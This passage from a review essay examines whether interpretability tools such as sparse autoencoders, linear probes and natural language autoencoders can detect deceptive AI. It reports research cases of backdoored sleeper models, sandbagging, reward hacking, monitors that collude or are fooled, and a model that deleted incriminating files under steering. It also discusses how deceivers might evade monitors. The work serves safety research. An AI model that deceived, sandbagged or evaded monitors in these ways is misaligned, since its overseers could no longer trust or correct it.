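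SAEs had a few successes. Karvonen and colleagues used SAE features to stop a model writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, and did better than the alternatives when labelled examples were scarce. Smith and colleagues considered this a rather niche task, involving a simple concept that an SAE would easily find. They gave little weight to any single failure, because the task might have been badly chosen. But they worried that good examples of SAEs outperforming other methods were so hard to find, given how much work the field had put in.

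### Why better scores didn't mean better tools

While these doubts grew, SAEs improved steadily on the field's usual measures. Researchers compared designs by how well they reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. Google DeepMind's team worked this way for much of 2024. In an earlier progress update, the team had said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

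Reconstruction error counts all variation in the activations equally, whether or not it is useful. For example, the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests might account for only 0.5% of the variation. One SAE could reproduce 90% of the variation but lose that direction, while another reproduces only 80% but keeps it. The first would score better, but the second would be better for detecting harmful requests. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that real SAEs' reconstruction error may be a poor guide to their performance on tasks people care about.

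Nobody expected SAEs to achieve perfect reconstruction with few, clear features, which would have avoided the problem. Google DeepMind later asked what a lower but nonzero error showed about what SAEs can do. The team felt that it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, even though its designs were scoring better.

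Interpretability scores can mislead too. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which nearly all the features respond to particular pairs of words, while only a few incomprehensible ones contribute to rebuilding the activations. If 99,000 of 100,000 features were simple in this way, the average feature would look very easy to understand, yet the dictionary would explain almost nothing. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often, which would expose this problem.

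Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority as part of a wider change of strategy. It still thought they had some use, but no longer enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them. Smith and colleagues had hoped that SAEs would transform almost everything else in interpretability, which would have better justified that much work. They acknowledged that it is hard to tell a fundamental fault from one that a better design could fix. They still wanted some people to study why SAEs failed on practical tasks, and said they might return to SAEs if there was progress on the main problems.

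### Finding things nobody looked for

Training a probe takes labelled examples, so somebody has to know what to look for first. SAEs still have the advantage of not needing labels. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, two of the three base64 features were easy to interpret, since one responded mainly to letters and the other to digits. The third was puzzling until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. Nobody would have trained a probe to check whether a model with 512 neurons could tell encoded text from other encoded data.

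Google DeepMind lists more important discoveries of this kind. SAEs have helped researchers find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead without writing the plan out. SAEs have also helped uncover a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. In each case, researchers got a hypothesis from the SAE that they could then test by other means.

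SAEs can also reveal faults in data. When Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected this before the main experiment, so the linear probe's excellent result depended partly on the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose such faults, for example by collecting the texts to which a linear probe responds most strongly. SAEs' advantage here may therefore be mostly convenience.

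These discoveries are still hard to judge because nobody knows the true features of a real model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested SAEs on synthetic data made from features chosen in advance. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may be organised differently, so 9% isn't an estimate of how much an SAE can find in Claude or Gemma. But the result makes it harder to assume that a dictionary of sensible-looking features is anywhere near complete.

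A low recovery rate hurts enumerative safety much more than discovery. Suppose a model has ten features that would alarm a safety team, and an SAE has an independent 9% chance of recovering each one. The SAE then has about a 61% chance of finding at least one, which might be enough to start an investigation, but less than a one in ten billion chance of finding all ten.

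## Can interpretability detect a deceptive model?

A deceptive AI system could pass a safety test by giving the same answers as an honest one, so its answers alone might never expose it. But faking the computations behind those answers looks much harder. Many researchers therefore named detecting deception as a main purpose of interpretability, and some argued that no other kind of tool could do it.

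*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, which it defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in somebody in order to bring about some outcome. A chatbot that gets a date wrong isn't deceiving anyone in this sense. A chatbot that flatters its users may mislead them, but its makers can measure the flattery in its outputs and train the model to do less of it. A strategic deceiver, however, might notice that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended.

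*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect such a deceiver to leave internal traces. A model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But a model that lies only when nobody can catch it, and keeps its story consistent across situations, probably has to keep track of both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. A probe might be able to detect both.

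### Early objections

Hubinger, who had written up Olah's hopes for auditing in 2019, later tried to work out how good the tools would have to be. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), he arranged the possible tools in eight levels and distinguished best-case from worst-case questions. A best-case question picks one piece of a model and asks what it does. A worst-case question asks whether a certain thing exists anywhere in the model. Detecting deception requires answering worst-case questions, because a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that its developers can't create in testing.

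| What the tools can explain | In a trained model | In the training that produced it | Even after developers train on the tools' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual parts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anything in a model that isn't trying to evade them | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Anything in a model that is trying to evade them | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Only the last two levels work on a model that is already deceptive, and Hubinger expected both to be extremely difficult. He merged two cells into level 7 because he suspected that the only way to understand a deceptive model was to watch its plans form during training. The research on induction heads was his main example of level 2, and Segerie wrote in 2023 that the field had not got past that level.

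The middle row also has a problem, because a developer could trust level 4 tools on an honest model but could not tell whether the model was honest. Hubinger saw one way around this at level 6. Developers could look for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and train the model never to acquire it. They would prevent deception without having to detect it, but the plan fails if a model can become deceptive in some other way.

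In *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, also from 2022, Hubinger added that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for a jungle, but the model may still seize power when the chance comes. Until then, it might behave well because it has concluded that obeying is to its advantage while someone is watching.

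This objection is much stronger against an audit before release than against a monitor that runs all the time. An auditor who searches the model's activations on ordinary prompts would be looking for a plan that doesn't exist yet. A monitor could still detect the plan when the model forms it, though the operators might then have only seconds to react.

Soares thought the problem was more fundamental than the limits of the tools. In his account, an AI system deceives its operators because doing so really would help it reach its goals, and a system good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit that one. He illustrated this with an invented AI that sends experiments to a biology lab. Its training has taught it to drop any thought about misleading the operators. It notices that long instructions lead to delays, but it can't think directly about the cause, which is that the operators are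 checking them. It therefore treats the delays as an ordinary scheduling problem, solves it with a general planning method, and ends up sending its instructions when the operators check least carefully. A detector that looked for thoughts about deceiving people would find none.

Soares admitted that the details of his story were implausible, and nobody has shown a real system behaving like this. He also expected the simple approach to appear to work on less capable systems. Detectors could therefore be useful now even if his objection is right, but the objection is a reason not to assume that they will keep working as models improve.

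*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that detecting deception is also difficult because calling a system deceptive describes its intentions, whereas interpretability describes the algorithms it runs. Nobody has a general account of how the two correspond. Researchers have found a direction in some models' activations that corresponds to refusing a request. An intention to deceive might have its own direction, or it might be a property of the whole network, with no part that a probe could pick out.

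One commenter suggested that researchers could avoid the problem if they could find what a model believes, because they would then only have to check whether its output contradicts that belief. This would catch every deliberate lie, and a company would rarely want its model to lie. One of the post's authors replied that this might work for a fact such as the capital of France, but probably not for a judgement such as whether a security measure is adequate, which the model may not store as a fact. A model could also mislead somebody without lying, by saying whatever the person wanted to hear without tracking whether it was true.

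### Nanda's six reasons

In May 2025, Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent AI. He had once believed that it could, and he was responding partly to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He used "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He didn't think black-box methods would reach that level either. He complained that people saw the flaws of black-box methods clearly but assumed that interpretability had none as serious, and he gave six reasons to think that it did.

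The first was that researchers miss things, because superposition spreads features over many neurons and tools such as SAEs make errors. The London boroughs missing from Anthropic's largest SAE support him. But the problem is worst when researchers search without a particular target. A probe for one known property reads the activations directly and doesn't need a complete dictionary of features, though it can still miss a property that the network doesn't represent as a direction.

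His second reason was the lack of ground truth. Nobody knows what is going on inside a large model, so researchers have to judge their explanations by indirect measures. They can partly get round this by planting a behaviour and checking whether their tools find it, as Casper recommended. For deception, the problem is worse than Nanda suggested in May. Later that year, he and his colleagues argued that researchers often can't tell whether a model's outward behaviour is deceptive.

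Nanda also pointed to the long tail of special cases and half-learned patterns that models seem to contain alongside some clean, understandable structure. He guessed that important abilities, including deception, belonged to the clean part, though he wasn't sure. If he is right, the long tail is a weaker objection to a deception detector than to an attempt to explain a whole model.

A commenter proposed a solution for the long tail. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter agreed in principle but objected that, as far as they knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts that researchers had studied. A third participant, apparently Nanda, disagreed if "understand" kept its current loose meaning, because an explanation can contain details that nobody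 has really understood. He thought he might agree under a stricter definition, but he still worried about what might emerge from combining many pieces that each made sense. His main concern was whether the plan was feasible.

The fourth reason, the difficulty of proving a negative, is the most important for deciding whether to release a model. Researchers can find evidence of a deceptive circuit, but if they find none, they may have missed one. Nanda was therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

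Finding signs of deception in a model can be much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a tool flags 30% of the deceptive models and, by mistake, 1% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 30 deceptive models and 9 honest ones, so the chance that a flagged model is deceptive is about 77%, up from 10% before the test. Of the 961 models it doesn't flag, 70 are deceptive, so the chance for an unflagged model falls only to about 7%.

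This asymmetry comes from the tool's low detection rate. If the tool found 95% of deceptive models instead of 30%, only about 0.6% of the models it passed would be deceptive, and a clean result would be quite reassuring. But to measure the detection rate, researchers have to test the tool on models they know to be deceptive. The fourth reason therefore depends heavily on the second.

Researchers can also check a positive result by other means. If an internal signal suggests that a model is hiding something, they can design a situation in which the model would reveal it. They may have to do this anyway. One commenter doubted that evidence from a model's internals alone would persuade other people that the model was deceptive.

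The fifth reason, scale, looks the weakest. Nanda noted that the best results came from toy models or outdated ones, but he thought this problem was solvable. He expected language models to do much of the work, which would introduce errors of its own. A full circuit analysis takes far more work as models grow, but a linear probe needs only one multiplication per number in the activation vector, and researchers have used probes on models with tens of billions of parameters.

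Finally, a capable AI might learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools couldn't read them. Nanda thought this might be harder than faking an answer, but he couldn't rule it out. Some sceptics argue from cryptography that a network can hide anything.

Nanda limited his forecast to what human researchers would achieve, and said he couldn't reason well about what a large number of AI researchers might discover. He also thought powerful systems short of superintelligence would be easier to check, and that helping with those would be enough to justify the research. He wanted companies to use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A layer that misses many problems still adds protection if it catches some that the others miss.

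### Do trained networks hide things that well?

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, accepts the mathematical claim in the argument from cryptography: a network's weights can in principle encode a deceptive behaviour that no feasible inspection would find, and even a fairly small network has room for one. But training builds networks through small adjustments that each improve performance on examples, rather than picking at random from all possible networks, and there is little reason to expect this process to produce anything like a well-designed cipher. Similarly, engineers prove important properties of some of the programs that people actually write, even though no method can do so for every possible program.

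The reply also suggests that a network's activity may separate into levels that can be studied separately, much as an engineer can calculate the loads on a bridge without following each crystal in the steel. Deception would be a high-level process, like following an argument. If only a few high-level processes were active on any token, a monitor could check them all with little computation. The post presents this as a plausible story and doesn't give it even a 50% chance of being true.

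This is a good answer to the claim that detection is impossible, but a weaker one to Nanda's worry about an intelligent system that deliberately conceals its reasoning. Hubinger expected such a system to be harder to counter than training itself, because training makes simple local changes that researchers may be able to follow, while a deceptive model can think about what its overseers are likely to look for.

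The FAR.AI team is more optimistic, at least about ordinary training. A model relies on its internal representations, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable. Ordinary training also puts more pressure on what a model writes than on how it represents things. The team therefore expects models to find it harder to hide from probes than from a monitor that reads their output. However, Cundy reports in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that models can sometimes learn to deceive despite a detector, particularly an inaccurate one.

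### What probes have caught

In a well-known early test in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried a probe on models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. To build the probe, MacDiarmid and colleagues recorded such a model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to a question like whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the two as the probe's direction. They used no examples of the trigger or the bad code. The probe separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with a score above 0.99 out of 1.

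It isn't clear that the probe detected deception. Smith and colleagues ask whether a model trained this way is deceiving anyone or only carrying out a conditioned reflex, and they take the probe's success as a hint that it was a reflex. A model that developed its own reasons to deceive might not have an internal on-off signal for a probe to detect.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, tried less artificial cases. They trained probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using simple material, such as statements the model made under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on quite different behaviour. In one test, the model plays a trading agent that receives an illegal tip, may trade on it, and then has to explain the trade to its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

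The probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999. When the researchers set the threshold so that the probe raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. A probe trained on short, obvious lies had therefore learned to detect something also present when the model lied to its imaginary manager. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged the performance too weak for a robust defence.

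### When deception is rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it can swamp a monitor if deception is rare. In a batch of 1,000,000 answers, let 100 be deceptive, and let the probe catch 99% of those and raise a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

correct alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Somebody who investigated every alarm would find real deception in fewer than one case in a hundred.

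The total number of alarms wouldn't help much either. An entirely honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million answers, and if the errors were independent, that number would typically vary by about 100 from one batch to the next. The partly deceptive model sets off 10,098, which is within that normal variation, so its operators couldn't tell from the total that anything was wrong.

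The usual remedy is a second check. Nanda suggested using probes as a first filter that takes little compute, then running a more compute-intensive test on whatever they flag, such as having another language model read the whole conversation. If the second check dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct ones, about 100 false alarms and 89 correct ones would be left, few enough for a small team to investigate by hand. This requires the two checks to make different mistakes, because a second model that flags the same innocent answers will dismiss far fewer false alarms.

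The example also assumes that the probe would be as accurate in real use as it was in tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on deception they had arranged, so this assumption would hold only if real deception looked similar inside the model.

### Were the test cases deceptive at all?

To evaluate a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't have them, and regard this as the main obstacle to progress.

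Detecting deception is hard partly because deception comes in degrees. A stick insect's shape misleads predators. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play misleads its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. The dangerous cases in AI resemble the poker player's bluff, and many of the examples in tests may resemble the dog's whining. One way to tell them apart is to vary what the victim seems to believe. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably acting from habit.

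In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded a bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It may have planned this, or training may have left it with a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, but say that finding out would take a separate investigation.

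Role-play also makes deception harder to identify. MASK, an honesty test that the AI company xAI uses in its risk management, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story. The model may have been playing a liar as an actor does, without intending to deceive the audience, so a perfect detector of deceptive intent might be right not to flag this response.

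Smith and colleagues looked for evidence that models could tell that MASK's scenarios were fictional. They asked four Google models how likely they were to receive MASK prompts in real use, and asked the same about prompts that developers had written. All except Gemma, a smaller model, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. Since that question might have suggested that some prompts were artificial, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It often guessed an AI researcher for MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. Even so, a model that recognises a fiction when asked about it may not have been treating it as one beforehand. The insider-trading test has the same weakness as MASK, since it also gives the model an elaborate character to play.

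A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept saying so through ordinary questioning and stopped only under strong evidence or pressure. A researcher might have labelled its answers as lies, but Gemini may have believed the prompt. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, the model nearly always returned to its usual identity when invited to stop role-playing. Two prompts that look alike to a researcher can therefore put the model in quite different states.

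Even an apparently clear test for deception can fail. Prompts in one dataset contained a question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help to build a weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. A wrong answer counted as deception if the model could normally answer the question correctly. But Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it had done so to frustrate the user's plan. This seems to have been a compromise between refusing and obeying the format instruction. The dataset's makers have since changed it.

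Despite these criticisms, a probe trained on role-play may also work on real deception, since machine-learning systems have often generalised from simple examples to harder ones. But a score of 0.999 on doubtful examples can't establish that it does. Smith and colleagues thought several possible solutions were worth pursuing, such as looking for any statement that the model believes to be false, or deliberately training models to deceive. But each one again raises the question of what the model believes or wants.

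Other results suggest that generalisation is uneven. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested SAE features labelled as related to deception. Using these features did not prevent models from lying strategically in a game, either because the automatic labels were poor or because the lying depended on computations spread across many features. The same researchers also wrote 149 prompts about insider trading, for which the overall patterns of SAE features showed some clear differences. These prompts involved a simple choice between obeying the rules and breaking them, which may have made the differences easier to find.

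EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest run by an open research group, found another limitation in the available tests. Many of the lies were false statements of fact, which a judge could check without knowing the model's aims. This makes detectors easier to score, but an AI could mislead users about how strong some evidence was, or whether a research idea was worth pursuing, without ever stating a checkable falsehood.

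### Models that underperform on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is easier to label because researchers can confirm it, at least in the laboratory, by giving the model a password that restores its full performance. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities might be approved for release when it shouldn't be.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, used this idea in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared sandbagging models, each of which had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on one or more tasks when given the password. The difference had to be repeatable and statistically significant on 100 questions. This excluded models that had lost the ability to do the tasks. The red team also prepared harmless models designed to look suspicious, which earlier contests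 of this kind had not included. The blue team then had to tell the sandbagging models from the others.

The blue team tried behavioural tests, tools that read the models' internals, and further training, but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. Some further training with correct answers recovered the hidden abilities, but the harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

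The red team had built the underperformance in directly, so the models didn't have to reason about when to fail. The designers chose this because future systems may not need a chain of thought to sandbag, but they admitted that it was probably too pessimistic about today's systems. A model that fails without reasoning about it may also lack the internal signs of scheming that a deception probe looks for. The result is therefore discouraging for anyone who wants a general lie detector now, but it doesn't show that probes would miss a model that was reasoning about how to fool its testers.

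The decoys may be the most useful part of the design because they let the designers measure false alarms, and the base-rate example shows how much those matter. If every odd model in the contest were deceptive, a detector that flagged all odd models would score very well.

### Is it easier to read what a model writes?

The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that checks the first one's output for signs of deception. The second model can use its general knowledge to recognise a suspicious plan in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a linear probe is fitted only to the distinction in its training examples. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* concedes that probes may generalise worse for this reason.

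The FAR.AI team built three models to show where such monitors can fail. One judged safety accurately in almost every case, but always approved its own answers when they helped with biological weapons. It could recognise its own answers without any label. Another solved a programming exercise by writing the expected result of the only test into its code, and defended this with a dubious argument. A weaker monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted the solution even after a warning to look out for this trick. The third always used the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and convincingly denied any such aim unless it received a password.

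These examples show that a monitor may be disloyal, gullible, or short of evidence. A linear probe has no aims, so it can't be disloyal, and no argument can persuade it. It also has access to information that the model never writes down. But the team made these models to demonstrate the failures of monitors, and did not report a probe that exposed the third model's secret, so the probe's advantage there is still theoretical.

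A contest that Anthropic ran in 2025 provides better evidence. Teams looked for a hidden aim that the company's researchers had trained into a model, and the team that could use only the model's inputs and outputs failed to find it. One contest can't settle the matter, since testers can use many methods. Nanda listed several, such as questioning many copies of a model separately and comparing their answers, or giving the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. One researcher who commented on his argument had been surprised over the previous year by how good black-box methods had become.

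A monitor is much more powerful if it can also read the chain of thought. Nanda thought in 2025 that this was an easier gain than interpretability, at least for the first very powerful systems. The intermediate steps that a model has to write down on a hard task may include a plan to deceive somebody. Smith and colleagues agreed that current models are much less capable when they can't write out their reasoning, and that all the most sophisticated examples of deception they knew of had relied on written reasoning. But they added that researchers who identify deception by reading the chain of thought will miss any that never appears there.

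The written reasoning may also become less informative. Models can do more and more computation before writing each token, and they might come to use words in ways that outsiders misread. Future designs might reason in activations without writing anything in plain language. One commenter on Nanda's argument, who works on safeguards for untrustworthy AI, already assumed that the systems most in need of monitoring would lack a readable chain of thought.

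Less readable reasoning would make probes more valuable but harder to test. Probes may be among the few ways left to see what a model is working out. But researchers can check a probe most clearly on examples where the model writes that it intends to mislead someone. Smith and colleagues considered labels based on such statements sound for the models of 2025. If later models stop writing down their intentions, researchers will still need probes to detect deception but will no longer have these examples to confirm that the probes are right.

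## What has it contributed to safety tests of models in use?

In 2025, Anthropic had to work out whether its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had become safer or had only learned to recognise safety tests. The tests were honeypots, invented workplace scenarios in which the model can gain something by misbehaving. In one, the model's actions go unlogged during a maintenance window, and it can use that time to delete files that incriminate it. According to the model's safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of these prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none of 100 prompts, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

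Anyone who read the model's answers could see that its score of 0% was suspect, but it was much harder to tell what the model would have done if it had believed the scenarios. Anthropic's interpretability researchers tried to find out by making the model less suspicious.

### Subtracting the suspicion

They used steering vectors, some of which they built from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example:

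direction = activations after "The following is a fictional scenario." − activations after "The following is a real scenario."

steered activations = activations − strength × direction

The researchers took the activations at the last token of each sentence and computed the difference. Because the two sentences differ by one idea, most of what they have in common cancels out, and the difference points roughly from "real" to "fictional". They then subtracted this direction from the activations at every token while the model worked through a honeypot. They made three more directions the same way, for instance by contrasting an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation. They also tried ten SAE features, including one for fake or suspicious content. They chose the strength by trial and error, so that it had a visible effect but left the model coherent, and they excluded garbled answers.

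Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, at a rate of 8–9% for the most effective and between 0 and 5% for most of the others. In the scenario with the incriminating files, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when one of the directions was subtracted. Its suspicion that it was being tested may therefore have influenced answers that didn't mention a test.

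A single pair of prompts worked best, which surprised Google DeepMind's researchers because they would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one. The prompts probably did well because people who already know which distinction matters can write it into them directly. With an SAE, they can use only the features it happened to learn, such as "fantasy" or "living in a simulation or dream", and each of these may cover only part of the idea. The comparison was also rough, because the researchers gave all the SAE features the same size but left the other directions at their original sizes, so some of the gap may come from differences in steering strength.

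SAEs did better in a second experiment, in which an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model. Two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour there, and one was the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. The researchers had found that feature by comparing an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one to see which features had become more active on the tests.

### Was the misbehaviour a side effect?

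Any large change to a model's activations might make it behave badly. A direction could also represent more than researchers intended. If the direction for "fictional" included some of the model's tendency to avoid harm, subtracting it would reduce that tendency, and the model would misbehave even if whether it was being tested had never affected its behavior.

To check the first possibility, the researchers steered with ten SAE features chosen at random, at the same size as the others. None produced any misaligned actions on the 100 prompts. If steering at that size caused misaligned actions 8% of the time whatever the direction, they would have seen about 80 cases. This control is weaker for the prompt-based directions, which weren't scaled to the same size.

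The second possibility is harder to exclude, but Anthropic points out that the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero on a test about financial crime. A direction that removed the model's scruples would probably have had some effect on that test too. Anthropic also collected ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots from an earlier version of the model, without steering it. The activity of the suspicion-related features predicted which answers would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. Suspicion therefore seems to explain a small part of the model's good behaviour.

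Google DeepMind describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic makes a weaker claim, because recognising a test might just remind a model of its principles. Steering can't show which explanation is right, although the first would be much more worrying.

Another method gave similar evidence of hidden suspicion without touching the activations. It compares the scores that two models give to each possible next token, and exaggerates the difference:

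amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

With Sonnet 4 as the old model, this method made Sonnet 4.5 say more often, and earlier in its answers, that it was in a test. In some cases the ordinary model hadn't said so at all. The method revealed the suspicion but didn't remove it, so the results couldn't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

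Developers could instead write more convincing tests, and Anthropic concluded that it needed them. Google DeepMind expects this to be difficult, because models can recognise text written by other language models, which rules out most cheap ways to produce tests.

### Finding an objective that researchers had planted

Nobody knows the true answer for Sonnet 4.5, but the organisers of a contest that Anthropic ran in 2025 knew it for their model, because Samuel Marks and colleagues had planted an objective in it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version of that model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku was made. Its makers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers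 during training. The preferences ranged from harmless ones, like a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, like an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide why. Its objective was to please reward models, including by exploiting their mistakes.

The human auditors didn't know any of this. Those who succeeded had training data that the black-box team, which failed, did not, and a small fraction of it consisted of the suspicious documents. Google DeepMind admired the exercise but noted that some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", or a search for text by its meaning. It doubted this would work on a real hidden objective, which might not have documents describing it.

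Later experiments with AI agents as auditors support this doubt. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the planted model, but they failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave some agents a plain search of the early training data. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and adding interpretability tools gave them no advantage. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they wrongly assumed that the fault lay there.

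The harder task is to find the objective without any training data. For that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a new tool.

### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
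3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

Neither SAEs nor NLAs need labelled examples, but people can read an NLA's output directly. The study's reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from the auditing game for agents without access to the training data. Agents with an NLA found the planted objective 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases in reward models.

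A 13% success rate would be more useful than it sounds if auditors could repeat the investigation, because twenty independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of at least one success. But they would also produce about 17 wrong reports, and auditors would have to work out which to believe.

The result also depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs from a later layer mentioned some of the individual preferences but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use and would have to train several NLAs. Training one for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 powerful graphics chips.

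### How much do the descriptions make up?

Nothing in the training rewards a description for being true. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained the verbalizer to imitate guesses by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to read passages of text and suggest what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each.

NLA descriptions can contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description referred to a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims was substantial and didn't fall during training, probably because a wrong detail can still help the reconstructor if it belongs to the right subject. When the researchers deleted claims from the descriptions, reconstruction worsened most after the loss of true claims, less after the loss of false claims about the right subject, and least after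 the loss of irrelevant ones.

Claims were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. These patterns help a reader judge the claims, but the researchers tested them only on claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is planning can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred.

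Researchers can test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. But a vector made from text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned.

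A second experiment avoided this weakness. The model's instructions implied that it would get a reward for even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention any particular number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

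### What Anthropic found before its 2026 releases

Anthropic used NLAs when testing Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so. In a test of whether it would do damage while writing code, 16% of cases showed signs that it thought it was being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations.

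To get these figures, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them suggested awareness of a test. This makes the percentages hard to interpret. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of a false alarm, about 26% of transcripts would count even if the model suspected nothing. The figure for real conversations is much lower, so such errors are unlikely to explain most of the difference. The measure also fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, and moved in the expected direction when they steered the model towards or away from suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing tests, not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

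They accept that asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested might also work. But they object that the question could prompt it to notice clues it had missed, and that a deceptive model might lie.

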